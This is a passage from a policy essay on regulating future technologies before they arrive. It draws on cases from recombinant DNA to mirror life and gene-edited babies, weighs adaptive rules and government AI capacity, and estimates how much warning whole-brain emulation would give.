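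An international summit in Washington that December concluded that it would be irresponsible to go further until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad agreement in society that the use was appropriate. The organisers did not say how to measure agreement or who would announce it. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies listed criteria under which clinical trials might be permissible, such as a serious disease and no reasonable alternative. Some critics thought this was a shift from prohibition to caution.

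In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called *CCR5* so that the girls would resist HIV. Their father carried the virus, but clinics could already prevent infection safely by washing sperm, so the experiment met no pressing medical need. That same week, Dr He published his own ethical principles for such work in a journal that later retracted them.

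The expert statements had no means of enforcement. Several American scientists knew of the plan beforehand and some advised against it, but none made it public. No international body existed to receive such a report. Chinese health rules from 2003 prohibited the procedure but carried no criminal penalty of their own. A court in Shenzhen later sentenced Dr He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and confirmed that a third edited child had been born.

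The births led to firmer rules than the statements had. China amended its criminal law in 2021 to cover the implantation of edited embryos, and the World Health Organization proposed, among other measures, a confidential way to report suspect research. The births opened a policy window of the kind Kingdon described, and people already had proposals from the earlier debate. Cobb notes that the most recent summit, in 2023, again opposed implanting edited embryos, and that the practice is illegal in most countries.

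Since late 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of this kind, through a spending-bill clause that lapses unless legislators renew it. An expiry date makes a rule easier to drop but doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider it, and legislators have renewed this clause each time, although it was supposed to be temporary.

The statements failed to stop one determined scientist, but nobody knows how many others they discouraged. They also gave his peers a standard by which to condemn him within days. Berg's group could not punish a breach in 1974 either, but it was asking only a few laboratories, whose leaders mostly knew one another, to wait several months for a meeting that was already planned. By 2018 thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, and the pause had no set end.

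### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Living things almost always use only one form, with left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. Mirror life would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and they are less likely to trigger an immune response.

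The same properties could make a whole mirror bacterium extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise their hosts in the same way. If neither could recognise a mirror bacterium, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. In December 2024, 38 scientists set out this argument in *Science*, backed by a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought nobody could build such an organism for at least a decade. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped after studying the risks.

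"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would not be exceptionally dangerous. This reversed the presumption at Asilomar, which had let most recombinant DNA work proceed with precautions. The recommendation also states what evidence would justify changing it, as a good preliminary guideline should. Researchers could not safely get all of that evidence by building the organism, but they can test how immune cells respond to separate mirror molecules.

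Scientific bodies reacted quickly. AAI (2025), an American society of immunologists, publicised the warning, and Think Global Health carried an article in which some of its authors described plans for meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore and a separate study by the US National Academies. At a meeting of 300 people at Asilomar in February 2025, on the fiftieth anniversary of the first, participants published 27 "entreaties", including one that rejected the idea that mirror life was inevitable. (A different group met at Asilomar that year to discuss neural organoids, small pieces of laboratory-grown brain tissue.)

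Funders had the most direct means of acting. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several US funders said that they would not support research aimed at creating mirror life, or that the synthetic biology they funded should avoid enabling it. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, added the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse. Governments have been slower. No country appears to have passed a law specifically against mirror bacteria, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, as a step towards stronger government measures.

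Experts agree more about when to start than about what to do. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a workshop poll in which 31 percent opposed prohibition, 27 percent supported it, and the rest took neither side. Yet 80 percent thought that governments should already be considering regulation. The 80 percent figure probably overstates support among biologists at large, because a workshop attracts people who take its subject seriously.

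It is hard to decide which stages of work on mirror bacteria to restrict. A ban on finished mirror bacteria would restrict no one today, but a government that waited until somebody was close to making one might be too late. Restricting the earlier steps would give more protection, but would also affect chemists who only want to make better drugs. Work on those steps continues. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and gave the example of mirror enzymes that laboratories had already built.

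So far the warning has changed what some researchers and funders say they will do. It has not yet been tested against anyone with a strong reason to ignore it, and the genome-editing statements failed that test.

### How much can four cases prove?

The cases differ in how early the rules came and in what happened to people who broke them.

| Case | First rule or statement | When researchers could do what it restricts | Strongest penalty |
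|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | By 1973 | Loss of federal funding |
| 14-day limit | 1984, law in 1990 | Nearly reached in 2016 | Ten years in prison |
| Genome editing | 2015 | About 2015 | None under the statements |
| Mirror life | 2024 | Not yet | Refusal of funding by some funders |

With so few cases, anyone can find a pattern by choosing which features to compare. The limit that was set long before the technology and backed by a prison sentence has held, and the statements with neither feature did not. But the 1974 moratorium had no lead time and no penalty, and it also held. Even if all four rules had clearly succeeded and had been picked at random, the evidence would be thin, because a kind of rule that works only 47 percent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding four times in a row.

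These cases are also not a random sample. Grace makes this point about Asilomar, where the best-known measures mostly achieved their immediate aims, as expected given that people singled them out afterwards for their importance. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups wrote early rules and 20 of the rules worked. If historians remember 80 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures, they will remember 16 successes and 8 failures. Early rules will then seem to work two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is one-fifth.

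People can also remember the failures of early rules more readily than the successes. The 2018 births of gene-edited babies made headlines around the world, but a scientist who read the 2015 statement and chose another project made none. Rules for technologies that never arrived are also easy to forget, and the Foresight guidelines on self-copying machines are now remembered mainly as an example in arguments like this one. Mirror life is on the list because it is recent and alarming. In thirty years it may look like a narrow escape, or like a false alarm, as the fears about K-12 do now.

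No one has seen what would have happened without the rules. Recombinant DNA would apparently have been safe anyway, so its guidelines probably didn't prevent a disaster, but they may have prevented a restrictive law. Comparing countries helps a little. Fredrickson notes that the Americans wrote a long code, while the British set minimum rules and let practice develop case by case. Both countries ended up with thriving biotechnology industries and no epidemic, which suggests that the form of the rules mattered less than people feared at the time. The comparison doesn't show what would have happened in either country without rules.

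Four cases can refute sweeping claims, since one counterexample is enough. The 14-day limit shows that a rule written decades ahead can bind the people it was meant for, and the births in China show that agreement among leading scientists is not always enough. The cases also show how particular failures happen, such as the missing revision procedure in 1976, and a drafter can guard against those failures without knowing how common they are.

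To estimate how often early rules work, someone would have to select the rules before looking at their outcomes. A historian could, for example, list every code and guideline that scientific academies proposed for new technologies between 1970 and 2000, including forgotten ones, and then find out what became of each.

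## Which preparations remain useful if the forecast is wrong?

A government that prepares for a future technology will probably be wrong about when it arrives, what form it takes, or both, but some preparations remain much more useful than others despite such mistakes. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered which work people should do early and which they should leave until later. He was writing about existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, but most of his reasoning also applies to governments.

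### Early work and late work

Ord's reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see how likely it is and what would help. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may find that a different part of AI mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. In either case, she would have achieved more by starting later, when she knew what was needed.

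Governments have the same problem with detailed rules. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which the US Congress passed to deal with home taping. Personal computers made the Act mostly obsolete almost immediately.

Ord weighs four factors against nearsightedness. One is course setting, which means checking whether an effort is going in the right direction and changing it if not. A research council that notices after one year that it is funding the wrong work can redirect nine years of a ten-year budget, but only one year if it notices after nine.

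Another is self-improvement, by which Ord means lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. Simplifying how the government hires technical staff would qualify, because it makes every later hire easier. A permanent expert office fits less well, because the government must keep paying salaries.

Work can also increase the labour or money available later. Ord notes that money invested at a few percent a year could buy twice as much labour in two or three decades, and he thinks an early hour spent recruiting supporters might yield a hundred hours of later work. The nearest equivalent for a government is probably to pay universities to train specialists who can then train others. Such growth eventually levels off, and Ord warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.

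The last factor is serial depth. Some tasks have stages that must be completed in order, no matter how many people are available. For example, before an agency can enforce a limit, parliament has to create the agency, and its staff have to learn to measure whatever the limit restricts. Ord is least certain about this factor, because the business examples he knows of suggest a head start of a couple of years at most. Public institutions may well need longer.

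He guesses that specialist research done now could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or course setting now could produce ten times as much value. He doesn't derive either figure. Based on these guesses, he recommends about a decade of mostly general work, followed by more research on specific risks.

That schedule relies on a forecast. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. If such AI came much sooner, people who had followed his advice might still be recruiting when they needed finished research.

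Suppose an hour of specialist work is worth 1 if the threat is close and 0.1 if it is distant. An hour spent on growth is worth 10 if the threat is distant, but nothing if the threat arrives before anyone can use the results. Growth is then the better choice unless the chance of an early arrival is above 91 percent. If growth only doubles the labour available, so that the hour is worth 2 instead of 10, this threshold drops to 66 percent. Ord's advice can therefore still be right when the forecast is fairly wrong, though there is less room for error if growth is slow.

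Nobody has systematically checked the advice against what happened, and a few forum comments can't settle whether it was right. When the Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again twelve years after it was published, the forum's curator asked whether effort over the previous decade had gone to the right things. One reader replied that people had repeatedly diverted talent and money from activities that were producing growth.

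Ord also accepts that some specialist research has to come early, because people need it to learn whether a risk is credible and which parts deserve attention. For example, a government might need to test a few AI models in detail before it knows what sort of experts to hire. Such research can also earn a subject academic respect and keep its supporters interested.

### Decisions that are cheap to correct

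Ord's method requires a judgement about how far away a threat is, whereas David Collingridge wanted people to rely on prediction as little as possible. According to Genus and Stirling, he adopted the philosopher Karl Popper's view that human error is unavoidable. Decision-makers who try to justify a choice completely in advance tend to hide their doubts. Collingridge thought they should instead choose options that let them find mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply.

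He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. If nobody can estimate this in advance, he advised choosing an option with low fixed costs, so that a wrong choice loses less money. He also favoured options that are insensitive to error, meaning that a mistaken choice makes little difference to the final result. Many small units are usually better than a few large ones in these respects, though they give up economies of scale.

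Suppose a government expects to need ten units of laboratory space to test a new technology. One large laboratory would provide all ten for 80. Small laboratories would cost 10 per unit, or 100 for all ten, but the government could add them as the need became clear. If it needed only two units, the small laboratories would cost 20 and the large one would still cost 80. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the large laboratory is cheaper on average only when the forecast has more than a 75 percent chance of being right.

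Collingridge extended this preference to politics. He followed the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought governments should make small changes that the affected groups negotiate among themselves. Collingridge wanted each group to have a veto and thought people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps.

Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation, a movement to bring ethical and public concerns into research, often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his remedy. On their reading, he offers a way to judge a technology without predicting its consequences, by asking whether its developers are open to criticism, include the people it will affect, keep alternatives available and proceed in reversible steps. People can check most of this today, even for a technology whose effects nobody can foresee.

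Collingridge's remedy has limits, some of which Genus and Stirling point out. Small steps may be too slow for problems like climate change. Collingridge also didn't explain how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them influence over more powerful groups. His vetoes could make this worse, since a company that profits from a design could block attempts to correct it.

Small steps can be irreversible too. A developer that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

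### How adaptive rules fail

Adaptive rules apply Collingridge's remedy to law. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends that regulators acting under deep uncertainty be able to tighten, loosen or redirect their controls as they learn. The usual designs all require someone to act later, and they tend to fail at that step.

An expiry date is useful only if legislators decide whether to renew the rule. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed for ten years, protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats with the government and with each other. Congress let it expire without concluding that it no longer worked. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025) reported that it expired on the same night as federal agencies' annual budgets, because lawmakers had failed to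 reach a funding deal.

Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the cyber information-sharing law briefly lapsed again early in 2026. Congress has since extended it only to 11 December 2026. Longer renewal has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has held it up because he wants to add provisions on free speech. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 35 business associations want Congress to use the annual defence bill to renew the law until 2035. Senators have not begun debating that bill, partly because of a dispute over military action involving Iran.

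The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), points out that short renewals and occasional lapses make it hard for companies to plan. Each renewal is also another chance for a rule to lapse by accident. If each renewal has a 90 percent chance of success, a rule that must be renewed every year has only about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten renewals.

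Expiry dates are therefore better for experimental restrictions than for protections that people have to rely on. But an expiry date doesn't guarantee a careful review, since Congress has routinely renewed the clause against heritable genome editing without much reconsideration.

Scheduled reviews avoid sudden lapses, but agencies can fail to hold them. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 reported American initiatives for revising rules. Only five combined a commitment to reconsider a rule with a serious effort to gather new evidence for doing so. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any had been kept.

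Some programmes studied their rules but seem not to have used the findings to revise them. Staff at the highway safety agency, which studied the effects of its past rules, knew of no case in which it had used a study to adjust one.

Air pollution was the best example they found. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards every five years. It has often been late, and several reviews began only after opponents sued. But the reviews changed which particles the agency tried to control. It first measured all airborne particles, then concentrated on those smaller than 10 micrometres and later 2.5, because studies had linked smaller particles more strongly to illness.

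Congress also paid for ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that researchers and funders have little reason to study a decision that looks permanent, so scheduling a review can prompt the research needed for it.

Agencies have understandable reasons to resist reviewing their rules. Enforcing a rule is awkward when it may soon be weakened, and officials who change their minds can look unprincipled. None of the five successful programmes started with enthusiasm inside the agency. A review clause is therefore more likely to work if outsiders can go to court when the agency misses the date, and if the review has its own budget. American panels used to revise nutrition standards about every five years, but since their core funding ended in 1995, they have done so only when they could find sponsors.

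Numerical triggers leave less room for delay because a rule takes effect when a measurement passes a stated level, but somebody has to choose the measurement in advance. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its leading reasoning system. Winter and Bullock conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete, and that changing it would have required a new bill.

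The $6 million covers one training run, so it understates DeepSeek's total spending, but a fixed threshold can still become outdated. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition. They admit that legislators probably chose a fixed amount of money to reassure small companies, and an agency that can change the number can't offer the same assurance.

Reporting duties depend less on choosing the right number, but the people who have the information need a reason to report it. McCray and colleagues explain that the US system for reporting the side effects of new drugs was weak because a busy doctor had to suspect the drug, doubt her own choice of treatment and then find time to write a report. Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, describes adaptive licensing, which relies much less on voluntary reports. Regulators approve a drug earlier for a limited group of patients, follow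 those patients through registries and health records, and revise the licence as results come in.

The US National Transportation Safety Board goes further and collects the evidence itself. It keeps teams ready to examine every civil aviation accident, without needing to predict which part of an aircraft will fail. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice on faulty DC-10 cargo doors. The board has since issued over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80 percent of them.

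Officials may be too timid to use emergency powers reserved for serious dangers, or may use them for something else. Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite a dispute between the US Department of War and the AI developer Anthropic in which, in their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They add that a government might need to take the same measures in a real emergency.

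### Building capacity before choosing rules

Under Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality," which follows the logic of option value, a government builds its ability to regulate AI but avoids heavy regulation for now. They assume that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that its military uses will eventually force governments to oversee it, and that the capacity to do so takes years to build.

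Winter and Bullock want governments to collect information, first through reports from developers, public disclosure and legal protection for whistleblowers, and later through independent audits. They also want governments to test the most capable models, help developers protect them from theft, share findings securely with allies and hire more experts than they currently need. Some of these experts could form a reserve corps, working in industry until an emergency. Winter and Bullock also oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws before Congress has decided what should replace them.

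They say that all this would burden companies very little. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The main cost would fall on taxpayers, and they argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". They think a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted would still be worthwhile, because a 5 percent chance of improving the transition to transformative AI is so valuable.

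This argument would justify almost any measure, so it doesn't help a government choose between them. It also works only if a failed measure does nothing worse than waste money, since a 5 percent chance of doing equal harm would cancel the benefit. Winter and Bullock do warn against counterproductive measures, but they also say that political capital is scarce, noting that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. A bill to protect whistleblowers may have to compete for time with a bill to fund model testing.

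Their case is stronger for the cheaper measures. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, points out that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart. The United States could spend much more without approaching unlimited spending.

Capacity can also serve the wrong people. The British government has made recruiting researchers from leading AI developers a performance target for its institute. The institute needs their knowledge, but some recruits may share the assumptions of their former employers or hope to return to those companies. Relying on a few experts is risky even without a conflict of interest. Genus and Stirling recall that one scientist's authority on lead in the 1930s resulted in a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

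Winter and Bullock consider the objection that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that reporting duties and testing are hard to abuse. But supervision by politicians can itself be a problem. A reader of Bullock's article replied that the Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which often regulates technology companies. Expert staff hired by one administration may have to work for another with very different aims.

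Preparations can also be misused even if the forecast is wrong. Suppose an expert office costs 1 unit, and a dangerous technology has a 30 percent chance of arriving. If it arrives, the government has a 60 percent chance of using the office well, for a gain of 10 units. The office is then worth 0.8 units on average after its cost. But if the office also has an 8 percent chance of being misused and causing 10 units of harm, whether or not the technology arrives, its average value falls to zero. This is a good reason to prefer the capacity to gather information over the power to compel people.

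Governments may also never use the options they have paid for. Another reader of Bullock's article observed that the harder problem is deciding when to act. Even with no risk of misuse, the office in the example would be worth its cost only if the government had at least a one-in-three chance of using it when needed. Legislators could raise that chance by naming the official who must decide and requiring a public explanation if that official rejects the office's advice.

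The most serious weakness of building government capacity is that it can preserve the government's options without preserving society's. An agency can hire excellent staff while businesses, schools and hospitals build their work around AI systems that then become hard to give up. Greater capacity does little to prevent this, so a government that relies on it also has to monitor how quickly people are becoming dependent on the technology.

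### Comparing the preparations

The ratings below are judgements. Low dependence on the forecast means a preparation would still be useful if the technology came much earlier or later than expected, or in a different form. An expiry date or a review can make a binding rule easier to reverse, but only if somebody acts on it.

| Preparation | Cost | Ease of reversal | Dependence on a correct forecast |
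|---|---|---|---|
| Research and monitoring | Low | High | Low, unless it follows only one design |
| Staff training and simpler hiring | Low | Medium | Low |
| Preliminary guidelines | Low | High, though habits may persist | Low for general principles, high for technical details |
| Reporting duties and whistleblower protection | Low to medium | Medium | Low to medium, because the law must define who is covered |
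| Expert office for testing and investigation | Medium to high, every year | Medium, because lost skills are slow to replace | Low if it covers many technologies, high if it covers one |
| Rules with a numerical trigger | Low until the trigger is met | Medium, or high if an agency can change the number | High |
| Powers held in reserve | Low until used, then possibly very high | Low once officials have used them | Medium |
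| Detailed binding rules | High | Low | High |

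## How much warning would whole-brain emulation give?

Estimates of when whole-brain emulation (WBE) might arrive range from the 2040s into the next century, but a government does not need a date if it would have enough warning to act. How much warning it gets depends largely on which of the necessary technologies arrives last.

### Recording, mapping and modelling

To emulate a brain, researchers would have to record what its neurons do, map how they connect, and build a model that matches both. They record activity in living brains, either with implanted electrodes or by filming neurons that have been genetically altered to glow when active. They map the connections after death, usually by slicing the preserved tissue, photographing each slice and tracing every neuron through the images. Software does most of the tracing, but people still have to correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading.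 Researchers then model each neuron with a set of equations and adjust the settings, such as how fast the neuron recovers after firing, until the model's activity matches the recordings.

The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues' report and its web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

| Animal | Neurons | Best recording of single neurons | Best map |
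|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 300 | About half of the neurons | About ten complete maps |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | About 80 percent of the brain | Whole brains imaged, proofreading under way |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete maps of both sexes |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million neurons | One cubic millimetre |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny samples from patients | One cubic millimetre, mostly not proofread |

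The worm *C. elegans* shows that emulating small animals is limited more by data than by computing power. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times as many as the worm has. Biologists published the worm's first wiring map in 1986, but there is still no good emulation, because a crawling worm bends and swings its head too fast for anyone to follow more than a third of its neurons. A short summary of the 2025 report *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, published that year under the same title, concludes that the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data.

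The shortage is much worse for mammals. Microscopes can record a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second. Recording all 70 million at 200 times a second, the rate Schons uses for a whole brain, would produce 700 times as much data. According to the summary, data collection has improved about fivefold per decade. At that pace, closing the gap would take roughly forty years, though physical limits may prevent it from closing at all.

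Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to study small animals to learn rules for inferring a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, and then apply those rules to brains that nobody can fully record. It is unknown whether this will work.

Computers nearly large enough to simulate a human brain exist. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons at 1/120th of natural speed, using 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run AI systems. The wiring was largely guesswork, extrapolated from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells.

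### What it would cost and when it might come

The recent cost of about $100 per neuron applies only to small animals. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches, and Schons estimates that proofreading one costs about $1,000. Mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require the full cost per neuron to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

The cost of proofreading brain maps is falling quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, tracing software from Google, reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80, which would cut the cost to between $90 million and $260 million. He expects the first mouse map to cost a few hundred million dollars in total. A human map would cost about $100 billion at current prices.

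Expansion microscopy could lower the cost of imaging a human brain. It swells brain tissue with a polymer until ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that this might cost about $4 billion, compared with $100 billion using electron microscopes. The lower estimate depends on combining the best tissue preparation with much faster microscopes, which nobody has yet done at the necessary resolution.

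The summary of the 2025 report projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. This looks optimistic because it would require a hundredfold fall in about five years, when the previous 165-fold fall took almost forty.

The summary forecasts emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and young fish, within the decade for a little over $100 million. Schons, who led the project, gives a range of three to eight years. The Allen Institute, a US research organization, repeated that range in May 2026, but one of its scientists co-wrote the report, so its estimate is not independent.

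Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation will follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, built with data from many brains, and to lack any individual's memories. If whole-brain emulation means copying a particular person's brain, the human emulation he describes for the late 2040s would not count.

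### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly walking, grooming and feeding beside a flickering image of its brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported Eon's claim that the emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons. Eon's chief executive wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

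*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) explains that Eon connected an existing, simplified model of the fly's brain to an existing model of its body. When the virtual fly touched sugar, the program activated the matching sensory neurons and let the signal spread through the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then read a few hand-picked neurons and translated their activity into commands such as "walk forward". The body model had already been trained to walk, so it could turn these commands into movement. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon simulated none of them. A three-line script that made the body groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

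Eon admitted most of this in a blog post, which far fewer people saw than the original claim. It called the visual activity in the video "somewhat decorative" and said that the work did not prove that wiring alone could reproduce a fly's behaviour.

In *The digital sphinx* (2026), neuroscientists at the University of Washington responded by attaching a model of a worm's brain to a virtual fly's body. They trained the connections between the two with reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for getting closer to a goal, and the fly walked. Since a worm has no legs, lifelike walking is poor evidence that a model reproduces an animal's brain.

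The paper's reviewers agreed with the warning but criticised the experiment. The team had not tested whether a randomly wired network would do as well, and one reviewer noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have contributed to the result. Another asked how the team would have recognised that the model was meaningless if they had not built it to be. Eon had published no scientific paper, so the team could not test its system directly.

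Zanichelli and colleagues say that brain emulation has no standard test of success. Carboncopies, a group that promotes emulation research, asks for agreed criteria in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*. A reasonable test would require a model to predict recordings that were not used to build it and the effects of switching particular neurons on or off. The model should also do worse when researchers scramble its wiring. Independent testers should run the test, since the field is small enough for conflicts of interest to be common. For example, one of the 2025 report's five authors owns shares in Eon.

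Less publicised work in 2026 was better evidence of progress. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe the published map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The map includes the part of the nervous system missing from Eon's model. Their team at Google also released preliminary data on both the activity and the structure of a single zebrafish's brain, the kind of data that modellers most lack. Januszewski and Jain still describe modelling the human brain as out of reach.

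### Why the last missing piece matters

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) estimates when WBE might arrive by generating 100,000 possible futures at random. Each future has its own level of biological detail that an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a path for the price of computing based on past trends. In the model, serious work on scanning starts within 30 years and takes about a decade on average, while the time needed to understand the scans varies much more. WBE arrives only when the computers, the scanning and the neuroscience are all ready.

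Among the futures in which WBE arrives, a quarter have it by 2053, half by 2064, and three-quarters by 2080. Only 2.4 percent have it before 2040. In a fifth of all the futures, computers never become powerful enough for WBE.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to that last result in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a response to an earlier version. He found it implausible that the price of computing would soon permanently stop falling, or that a project's budget would never grow. Sandberg's later version includes a variant in which the price never stops falling. Surprisingly, this delays the median to 2115, because the new curve follows the slower long-run trend and misses the rapid gains after 2000. The choice of curve alone shifts the median by 51 years, almost twice the gap between the quartiles. Sandberg says the model largely combines his own guesses.

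The model is more useful for explaining how suddenly emulation could arrive. If computing power comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and will be waiting for machines large enough for a human brain, so everybody will have years of warning. The first emulations will be few and expensive. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough could follow a long period without visible progress, during which governments may have stopped watching. Computers would by then be more than powerful enough, so many emulations could follow the first almost immediately.

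If the price of computing halves every two years, and neuroscientists work out how to emulate a brain 20 years after $1 million could first buy the hardware to run one emulation, the same money would by then buy enough hardware to run about 1,000. In some of Sandberg's scenarios the number is in the billions, though he is unsure how seriously to take those cases.

Computing power is the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of the model's successful futures, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. With older computing data, neuroscience is last in 51 percent. The model therefore doesn't show which case is more likely, but the worm's history is a reason to worry about the sudden case.

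An early breakthrough would be less dramatic. The LessWrong essay estimates that each human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the H100 chips that AI companies use, at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At 20,000 chips each, the essay's middle figure, all the AI chips it projects for the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations. Each could run at no more than about five times human speed, because its chips would have to synchronise 10,000 times for each simulated second. Cheaper chips would allow more copies, but faster emulations would also need much faster connections between chips.

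### Would advanced AI come first?

The same essay argues that human emulation is unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, while forecasts for human emulation start in the 2040s. Emulation could come sooner if it attracted as much money as AI does, but the author considers this unlikely.

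AGI could then shorten the wait for WBE. According to the essay, AGI would take over proofreading and experiment design, leaving mainly the physical work. Researchers would need 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons change with experience, partly because lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take another two to four months, and scanning a human brain would take two to four more. The essay estimates a total of about six months if nearly everything works the first time, but says it could easily exceed a year.

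The author made these rough estimates with the help of Claude, an AI model. The first step is especially uncertain because nobody knows how many measurements it would take. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The author also assumes that even a superintelligent AI would find no fundamentally better way to scan a brain, but admits not having looked very hard.

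Schons is more doubtful that AI will help. He points out that the work has dozens of interdependent steps, and that chemistry limits the speed of many of them. But he is discussing recent AI progress, while the essay's scenario involves AI that could run the whole research programme with some $10 billion of equipment. Both could be right, since WBE might remain decades away until AI reaches that level, then arrive within a year or two.

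### Signs to watch for

The periods below are rough. The first two rows use Schons's central dates, and the others draw on the essay's estimates.

| Sign | What it would show | Notice before human emulation |
|---|---|---|
| A fly or young fish emulation that passes independent tests | Modelling works when researchers can measure almost everything | 13 to 20 years |
| A mouse emulation that passes the same tests | Researchers can infer what they cannot record | 8 to 19 years |
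| Orders for thousands of suitable microscopes | Somebody is planning to scan a human brain | Several months to a few years |
| A proven way to infer activity from structure, when scanning and computers are ready | The last obstacle has gone | Possibly less than a year |
| AI that can run most neuroscience research | Only the physical work remains | Six months at the least, probably over a year |

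Emulating a mouse brain would be a better warning sign than emulating a fly brain, though it would come later. Success with a fly would not show that researchers can manage without complete recordings, as they will have to for a human brain. The essay estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, which would be hard to hide.

Britain passed its law on embryo research eight years after appointing the Warnock committee. A verified fly emulation would probably leave enough time for a similar process, so a government could put off most of the detailed drafting until one is achieved. But the last two signs would leave too little time to start from nothing, and the final one would come from AI companies, so a government that watched only neuroscience laboratories could miss it.

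## What should be settled before brain emulation arrives?

Most laws on whole-brain emulation can wait until somebody has convincingly emulated a fly. Researchers face some moral decisions sooner, because they are already building models of animal brains, and one of these models might become able to suffer before anyone knows how to detect this.

### An emulated mouse

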